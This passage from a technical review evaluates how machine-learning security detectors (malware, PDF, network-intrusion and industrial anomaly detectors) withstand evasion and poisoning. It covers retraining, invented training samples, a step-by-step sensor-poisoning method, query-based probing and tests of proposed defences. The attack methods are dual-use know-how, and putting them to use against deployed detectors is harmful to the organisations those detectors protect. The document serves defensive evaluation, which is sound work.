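Pseudo-replay preserved about as much robustness to PGD as joint training did, without any of the old attack data. This is an easy test, however, because FGSM and PGD search for the same kind of change, so the new attack samples resemble the old ones. That may not be true when an attacker switches from changing pixel values to shifting pixels. Some of the loss in the first row may be due to the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause, rather than forgetting in the usual sense.

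The last two rows matter more for a deployed detector. After adversarial training, further training on unaltered images reduced accuracy under PGD to 15.19%. A developer who adversarially trains a detector once and then updates it on ordinary data may remove the protection with each update. Tests on unaltered data would not reveal this and could show an improvement.

### Retraining without adversarial samples

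Routine retraining can still hinder an attacker whose information is out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks*, tested this on three network intrusion detectors without adversarial training: a small neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine (SVM), which here draws a straight boundary between harmless and malicious flows.

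The researchers retrained the detectors each day on a random sample of all the data collected so far, which reduces forgetting. The attacker had full access to one day's detector and used its gradients to alter flows. The researchers tested the attack on that detector and on the next two days' detectors. The table gives the share of attack flows each detector flagged under PGD.

| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
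|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| SVM | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

One day of retraining restored most of the lost detection. The small neural network's overall accuracy fell from 99.7% to 75.0% under attack, then recovered to 94.6% the next day. It slipped to 92.9% the day after, so the second round of retraining added no further protection for that model.

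The convolutional network's accuracy fell further, to 58.4%, even though it still caught 92.0% of attacks. The researchers had altered harmless flows as well, and most of the errors were false alarms.

After retraining, all the SVM's scores matched those before the attack to three decimal places. This is surprising because a linear model trained on overlapping data would normally keep similar weights and remain vulnerable to similar changes.

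elShehaby and Matrawy assume that an attack takes a day or two to prepare, so the attacker always works from an old model. In effect, yesterday's detector is a substitute for today's, and the experiment measures how well attacks transfer between the two. As in the Gmail case, an attacker might do better with several substitutes, here by collecting several days' models and looking for changes that fool all of them, or could just calculate new gradients each day. The experiment tested neither.

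Daily retraining may still be worthwhile against attackers who probe slowly, because each update makes some of their results obsolete, but it does not remove the weakness they are exploiting. The experiment also altered feature values rather than the traffic itself. It used the dataset's labels, whereas an operator would have to label each day's traffic before retraining that evening.

### Preparing for variants before they appear

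*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) tries to widen the training data before new versions of an attack appear. The method is for the first days of a malware campaign, when defenders have only a few samples of a new family.

The detector, MalConv, reduces the bytes of a program to 128 numbers before classifying it. Phantomware invents new sets of 128 numbers and never builds the programs that would produce them. It starts from harmless programs that either lie close to the new family or lie at the edges of the harmless data. Then it moves each one towards the malware:

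m = g + αΔ

Here g represents the harmless program, and Δ points from the average harmless starting point to the average sample of the new family, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two groups. The method picks α at random between 0.1 and 1. If a program's first two numbers were (1, 2) and Δ were (4, 0), the result could be anywhere from (1.4, 2) to (5, 2). The developer labels the results as malware and retrains only the detector's last layer.

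Rullo tested this on 57 malware families. For each family, the original detector trained on just five samples from that family, along with a large collection of other malware and harmless programs, and was tested on the family's ten newest samples. It caught 510 of the 570 test samples, including all ten for 34 of the families. Rullo then fine-tuned the detector for each of the other 23 families with 50 invented samples. Detections in those 23 families rose from 170 of 230 to 218, which would bring the total to 558 if the other 34 families kept their perfect scores.

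The false-positive rate also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Rullo did not compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate, so lowering the original detector's threshold might have produced some of the same improvement. In another test, moving the harmless programs towards a randomly chosen, unrelated malware family worked at least as well for 9 of the 23 families. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from making the detector more likely to flag any program.

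Rullo compared Phantomware with adversarial training on working programs. Applying eleven attack techniques to each of the five real samples took about 655 minutes per family in total and produced between 2 and 155 evasive programs, while Phantomware took about six minutes. Detection after training was similar for most families, but Phantomware did better on five.

The variety of the samples mattered more than their number. The original detector caught one of the ten newest samples of the Vflooder family. Retraining it on five adversarial samples from one technique raised that to all ten, while retraining on 49 samples from another raised it only to four. *REPLICANT* also found that more varied samples gave better protection.

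Rullo proves that attack techniques are not guaranteed to produce even one evasive sample, and treats this as a reason to prefer invented samples. This is a fair objection to relying on attacks to supply training data. But if a search fails because the detector already catches every working version of the malware, the developer has nothing to fix. A failed search is more serious when evasive versions do exist.

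The updated detectors also caught 1,886 (96%) of 1,961 adversarial samples that had evaded the original detector. Nobody had adapted these samples to the updated detectors. Like the daily retraining experiment, this result shows that old evasions tend to stop working when the detector changes. An attacker who tested new samples against the updated detector might do much better.

### When the attacker supplies the training data

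Retraining also exposes a detector to poisoning. A detector trained only on normal data typically learns from recent data that raised no alert, so an attacker can influence it by sending data it accepts.

Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov analysed a simple case in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The detector stores n normal points and flags anything further than a radius r from their centre. The attacker wants it to accept an attack that lies well outside that radius. Their best approach is to keep adding points at the edge, in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts each one and the centre moves a little, so the next point can lie a little further out.

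How far the centre moves depends on what the detector does with old data. Suppose it keeps a fixed number of points, n, and each new point replaces one at the current centre. The new point is r away from the one it replaces, so the average moves by r/n. After i points, the centre has moved i·r/n.

If the detector keeps everything, the first new point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i points the total is

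r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

Each point has less effect than the one before. The attack becomes acceptable once it is within r of the centre, so an attack at a distance of 3r requires the centre to move by 2r. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs roughly this many points:

| Distance of the attack from the original centre | Fixed number of points | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
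| 2r | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3r | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 6r | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Keeping all the data means a distant attack needs far more points. It also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes, because the same arithmetic applies to harmless data. Discarding the oldest points is less secure than the fixed-number column shows. The first points discarded lie around the original centre, behind the moving one, so each replacement shifts the average by more than r/n. After 1,000 replacements the centre has moved about 1.72r instead of r.

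These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that only a share v comes from the attacker and the rest lies around the original centre. When the centre has moved a distance c, an attacker's point pushes it forward by r/n and a harmless point pulls it back by c/n. With a fixed number of points, the two effects balance when

v · r = (1 − v) · c, or c = r · v/(1 − v)

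An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05r, however long the attack continues. An attacker who supplies more than half can move it by more than r. The detector then starts to reject ordinary data, which no longer pulls the centre back, but the false alarms may reveal the attack.

An autoencoder is harder to shift by poisoning because it has no single centre. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison autoencoders that protect industrial plants. Their attacker controls a sensor and sends the same false readings to the plant's controller and to the detector. For example, the attacker might report a low water level so that the controller overfills a tank. Unlike the attackers in Erba and colleagues' work, this attacker cannot send the detector different readings from those the controller receives, so the detector has to learn to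 accept the false ones.

The attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. The simpler of two methods works in small steps:

1. Start from a normal reading and try one halfway towards the attack.
2. If that would raise an alert, take a smaller step.
3. When the detector accepts a reading, let it retrain on that reading and continue from there.
4. Stop when the attack itself no longer raises an alert.

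The other method works backwards through the training process to calculate how each poisoned reading would change the detector.

On an artificial signal that rose and fell between −1 and 1, the simpler method could hide attacks of up to 0.4, twice the detector's alert threshold of 0.2. The number of poisoned readings grew in proportion to the size of the attack. With real data from the SWaT water plant, the detector withstood poisoning for all ten attacks tested. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are more robust to poisoning than models for malware or images.

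Adding the poisoned readings to the earlier training data, rather than replacing it, probably helped the detector, because it still had to reconstruct the old normal readings as well as the new false ones. The centroid detector is also harder to move when it keeps all its data. The attacker's goal was strict too, since the poisoned detector had to accept the attack without raising any false alarms on clean data. An attacker who could tolerate a few false alarms would have more options.

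The choice of attacks also matters, because Kravchik and Shabtai left out five other attacks on SWaT sensors whose readings had changed so much between the training and test periods that the detector modelled them poorly. An operator would have the most reason to retrain for those sensors.

Later the same year, the same two researchers and a colleague reported the opposite result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020). They found that the same two kinds of poisoning were effective on both artificial and real industrial data. The ten failed attempts on SWaT therefore show how that detector handled those attacks, but not that a retrained autoencoder will resist poisoning elsewhere.

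## What should the operator of a deployed detector measure and change?

Someone has to notice that the detector is failing before retraining can start, and the number of alerts is a poor indicator of failure. Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%. The table compares a day when the detector works well with a day when attackers have learned to evade it.

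| | Detects 99% of attacks | Detects 25% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Attacks flagged | 99 | 25 |
| Total alerts | 10,098 | 10,024 |
| Attacks missed | 1 | 75 |

When missed attacks rise from 1 to 75, the number of alerts falls by only 0.7%. The number of false alarms would often vary by 100 or so from one day to the next by chance, which is enough to hide a drop of 74. If the false-positive rate drifted to 1.4%, as it did in one of Zaro's tests on later traffic, the number of alerts would rise by about 4,000 even while the detector was missing these attacks.

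The share of alerts that are real attacks is more informative, because it falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 400. An analyst who checked 500 alerts a day would find about five attacks on the good day and one on the bad day. But the drop could also mean that attackers had launched fewer attacks. Checking flows that raised no alert would be even slower, since the analyst would have to check about 13,000 random flows to find one missed attack. To measure the detection rate, the operator needs attacks that are already labeled.

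### A test plan

Five tests cover most of what an operator needs to know. The operator should run each one at the deployed detector's threshold and report the false-positive rate alongside the detection rate.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Alter known attacks by several methods and amounts | Whether a familiar attack can get through in disguise | Whether the detector catches unfamiliar attacks |
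| Leave out one attack family at a time and retrain | How much detection depends on having seen that family | How much the next new attack will resemble the ones left out |
| Train on earlier data and test on later data | How ordinary change affects false alarms and detection | How attackers will respond to this detector |
| Let a skilled tester design attacks for this detector | How much effort one successful evasion takes | That no easier evasion exists |
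| Introduce a new attack unannounced and time the response | How long an attacker could keep using it | Whether staff would notice a quieter attack as quickly |

The held-out test has to use retrained copies of the deployed detector, because the detector itself has trained on every known attack family. The results therefore describe the training method rather than the deployed detector. As Zaro's results showed, test results can vary so much between training runs that one copy is not enough.

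Small tests also leave the miss rate uncertain. If a detector catches all 20 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. If it catches all 100 attacks in a larger test, the figure is about 3%. Both figures assume that the attacks are independent, so they don't apply to 100 flows from one scripted attack.

The tester in the fourth row should try simple methods as well as calculated ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks and defences, gives an example from ID.me, a face-recognition service that US states used to verify benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. According to prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences verified while wearing various wigs.

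Time to recover is worth measuring in stages. Suppose 75 attacks a day evade the detector, the operator takes 14 days to discover this, and retraining and deployment take another two. In those 16 days, 1,200 attacks get through. Halving the retraining and deployment time would block 75 of them, while halving the discovery time would block 525. Faster retraining methods therefore help most when the operator already discovers evasions quickly.

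Combining these results into one robustness score requires assuming a particular mix of attacks, which attackers have good reason to change. Suppose detector A catches 95% of altered known attacks and 20% of new ones, while detector B catches 80% and 60%. If 90 of the day's 100 attacks are altered versions of known ones, A misses 12.5 on average and B misses 22. If attackers switch to an even mix, A misses 42.5 and B misses 30.

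### Features the attacker cannot change

The first, second and fourth tests need attacks that someone has already thought of. An operator can also make changes that depend less on predicting attacks, such as building the defence around something the attack needs in order to work.

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tried this with detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would break the attack. For example, many malicious PDFs need an instruction that runs a script when someone opens the file.

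To find such features, the researchers deleted one object at a time from malicious files and ran the rest of each file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records a file's behaviour. If the file still behaved maliciously, the attack did not need that object. They then replaced each remaining object with a harmless one and tested again. The detector SL2013 had 8 conserved features out of 6,087, and another detector, Hidost, had 7 out of 961.

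They next trained both detectors on adversarial samples in which every feature except the conserved ones could change. The test attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files and uses a sandbox to check that the malware still works. The table gives the share of malicious files that each detector still caught.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16% | 2% |
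| Adversarial samples, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Adversarial samples, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML's own samples | 96% | 98% |

Training on EvadeML's samples did about as well, but the protection did not carry over to MalGAN, an attack that adds features from harmless files. Detectors prepared for EvadeML caught none of the files altered by MalGAN in most cases. The versions trained with fixed conserved features caught them all, although they had not been trained on MalGAN's samples either.

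The improvement probably comes from excluding impossible attacks from training. If the search can remove the script that makes a file dangerous, the result may look like a harmless file, and the detector learns to flag it. This would also explain why, at very low false-positive rates, holding the conserved features fixed usually reduced detection of unaltered malware less than letting every feature change did.

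Conserved features make a poor detector on their own. In the test data, 4% of harmless files used JavaScript and 14% of malicious files did not. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack that exploited a bug in how a third detector, PDFRate, extracts features. Against this attack, a version of PDFRate that used only conserved features caught none of the files, while a version that used all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed during training, caught 98%.

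Other operators face two further difficulties. The researchers defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features, but most measurements of network flows are continuous. They also derived their list from existing malware, so an attacker who finds a way to do damage without a script may not need any of the features on it.

### Less feedback and fewer free attempts

An operator can also make the detector harder to study by hiding its scores and delaying its decisions. The secret key that Google added to Gmail's file router, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, similarly keeps attackers from getting an exact copy of the model.

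Attackers can still evade a detector that hides its scores if they can see which attempts get through. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested five attack methods in this setting against a group of three neural networks. The attacker could change 22 features, mostly timing-related, by a limited percentage. Success rates over 50,000 malicious flows ranged from 8.0% to 13.9%, and the methods needed between about 200 and 42,000 queries.

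The method that needed the fewest queries also had the highest success rate. A limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped the other four methods without affecting this one.

Even 200 attempts may be noticeable, because they tend to resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues propose recording recent flows from each internet address, measuring how similar they are, and blocking an address that appears to be probing. They report that this defence and two others, voting and adversarial training, can restore detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic. That figure does not show how much detecting probes contributes.

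The record covers only one address at a time, so an attacker who controls 200 machines could send one probe from each, and no address would show a pattern. A strict similarity limit could also block harmless programs that send many similar flows, such as hourly backups.

Neither measure affects attackers who never probe the detector and instead work on a substitute model or make the blind changes that *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* describes as most practical. Withholding feedback still takes little effort and is worth doing, but the operator should not count on it to stop those attacks.

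### Independent layers and human reviewers

Running several detectors can catch more attacks than running one if they miss different attacks. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of attacks and the operator investigates an alert from any of them. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of attacks get past all three, compared with 20% if they all miss the same attacks. If each detector also has a false-positive rate of 1%, the three together could flag up to 3% of harmless flows, or 30,000 in a million.

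Zhang and colleagues used this rule with their three networks, treating a flow as harmless only if all three classified it as harmless. One attack succeeded 20.1% of the time against the convolutional network alone and 8.0% of the time against all three together. For nine of the 14 attack types in the data, including botnet traffic and several forms of denial of service, success rates fell to nearly zero in at least one version of the test.

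Infiltration, in which the attacker is already operating from inside the network, still succeeded more than half the time. Combining detectors cannot add information that all of them lack, and these detectors were bad at recognising infiltration even before the flows were altered. In the version of the test where they had to classify flows by attack type, they labelled 88% of unaltered infiltration flows harmless.

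A later result suggests that the three networks also shared weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues retrained them on adversarial samples, then retested them on old samples. Between 40% and 53% of the samples prepared against a single network still fooled it, while 81.5% of those prepared against the whole group still evaded detection. As with the Gmail substitutes, such samples probably exploit something the models share, and these three had learned from the same features of the same data.

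Layers are therefore more likely to be independent if they observe different things, such as network traffic and the behaviour of programs on each machine, but this does not guarantee independence. Vassilev and colleagues note that models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, are not automatically more robust, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several kinds at once.

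Human reviewers are a different kind of layer, because an input that confuses a model may be obvious to a person. In the phishing case, about one in 46 of the uncertain pages sent to analysts was adversarial, so reviewing them was a far better use of time than reviewing random flows. But analysts who see only uncertain cases will miss new attacks that the detector confidently accepts, as it did with some in the web-traffic study by Kisielewicz and colleagues.

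An operator can check for this by sending reviewers some flows that reached important servers and that the detector confidently accepted. The operator can also add known attacks to the review queue to measure how many the reviewers miss. Reviewers are likely to miss more if an attacker floods the queue with false alarms.

### Did the attacker know the defence?

Researchers claim that many new defences work better than these basic measures. Three recent proposals show why an operator should look first at how the researchers tested each defence.

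Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the most informative test, which also gave the least favourable result. Their attacker knew the defence and had a bypass rate of 57% on CIFAR-10. The verifier is called "signature-guided" because its training samples imitate the classifier's internal activity for genuine members of a class.

The signatures did not help with detection. Removing them lowered the bypass rate to 51%, although it also made the verifier less accurate on unaltered images. Removing the training on attacks aimed at the verifier raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8% in a single run. Simpler detectors, such as one that rejects images when the classifier has low confidence, let through at least 97% of attacks that targeted them directly.

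All these results are for image classifiers at a false-positive rate of about 5%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the verifier caught only 21.5% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) also tested an attacker who knew the defence, but their test is less convincing. AMDS combines six network intrusion detectors and gives each flow a suspicion score based on three signals: how uncertain the combined prediction is, how much the models disagree, and how far the flow is from normal traffic. It uses the third signal to estimate the broad category of attack, then adjusts the weight of each signal to suit that category.

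The abstract gives a 4.2% success rate for attackers with full knowledge of the system. The same attacks did slightly worse against the six models without AMDS:

| Attack | Accuracy without AMDS | Accuracy with AMDS |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for AMDS, first version | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Designed for AMDS, improved version | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Standard PGD with a limit on the combined change | 83.4% | 80.5% |

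The 4.2% matches the error rate of the undefended models under the improved attack. With AMDS, the error rate was 5.6%. The attacks designed to lower AMDS's suspicion score never did so, and they did much less damage than a standard attack that ignored the defence. An attacker who knew about AMDS could have used the standard attack instead. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that they tried only two variants and that the result is no guarantee.

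AMDS did help against one kind of change, random noise added to the flows, where it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 83.8%. But on a second dataset it made almost no difference overall (52.9% and 52.7%). The researchers also set its detection threshold to allow 10% false positives, which could mean 100,000 extra cases to examine at a million flows a day. They leave open how well AMDS would handle an attack family it had never seen.

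*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes a system meant to mislead attackers who probe a detector. The system monitors signals such as response time for sudden changes. It then adds random noise to the features that an attacker seems to be studying, so that a 600-byte packet might appear as 603 bytes. The attacker gets unreliable answers and, in theory, cannot work out where the decision boundary lies.

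| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attacks flagged before | Attacks flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Samples from a substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Search for the decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

The researchers present these results as improved robustness because accuracy rose every time. But the detector flagged fewer attacks every time. In the first test, missed attacks increased from about 118,000 to about 140,000, while false alarms fell sharply. About 11% of the flows were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alert would also have been 89.1% accurate. (The last row comes from only 100 flows, about ten of them attacks, so its 1% cannot be exact.)

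In a separate test, the defence changed only 100 of 1.3 million flows, and accuracy was 99.3%. The undefended detector was equally accurate on ordinary traffic, so the defence does little harm when it is almost never active.

None of the three simulated attackers knew about the added noise. An attacker who did could repeat each probe and average the answers, because the noise is as likely to raise a value as to lower it. A hundred repeats would cut the typical error to a tenth, but the operator would also have a hundred times as many probes to notice.

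### What NIST says about the limits

Vassilev and colleagues find that testing is weak across the field, which they attribute to how difficult and slow it is for researchers to try to break their own defences. Their taxonomy describes the design of defences as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because many tasks have no algorithm that is proven secure.

Besides adversarial training, it names two approaches that have held up so far. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, so one can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the result. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a particular network, but it takes a lot of computation and does not yet scale to large models. Like adversarial training, both reduce accuracy somewhat, require extra computation, and cover only changes of the kind and size that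 the developer specified.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on several measures instead of one. A defence is clearly better only if it improves one measure without making another worse. By that standard, AMDS is a trade-off. Compared with the six models alone, it raised accuracy under attack from 80.9% to 84.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered flows from 98.3% to 96.3%. An operator with few analysts might reasonably prefer the six models alone.

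The taxonomy says that testing remains useful despite the theoretical limits, because closing off the easier attacks may raise the required effort beyond what an attacker can or will put in. It deliberately does not say how much risk an organisation should accept, but it suggests that high-stakes uses may need measures other than testing. In the password-guessing example, the operator could require a second proof of identity at login, so that a correct guess the detector missed would not be enough to get in.
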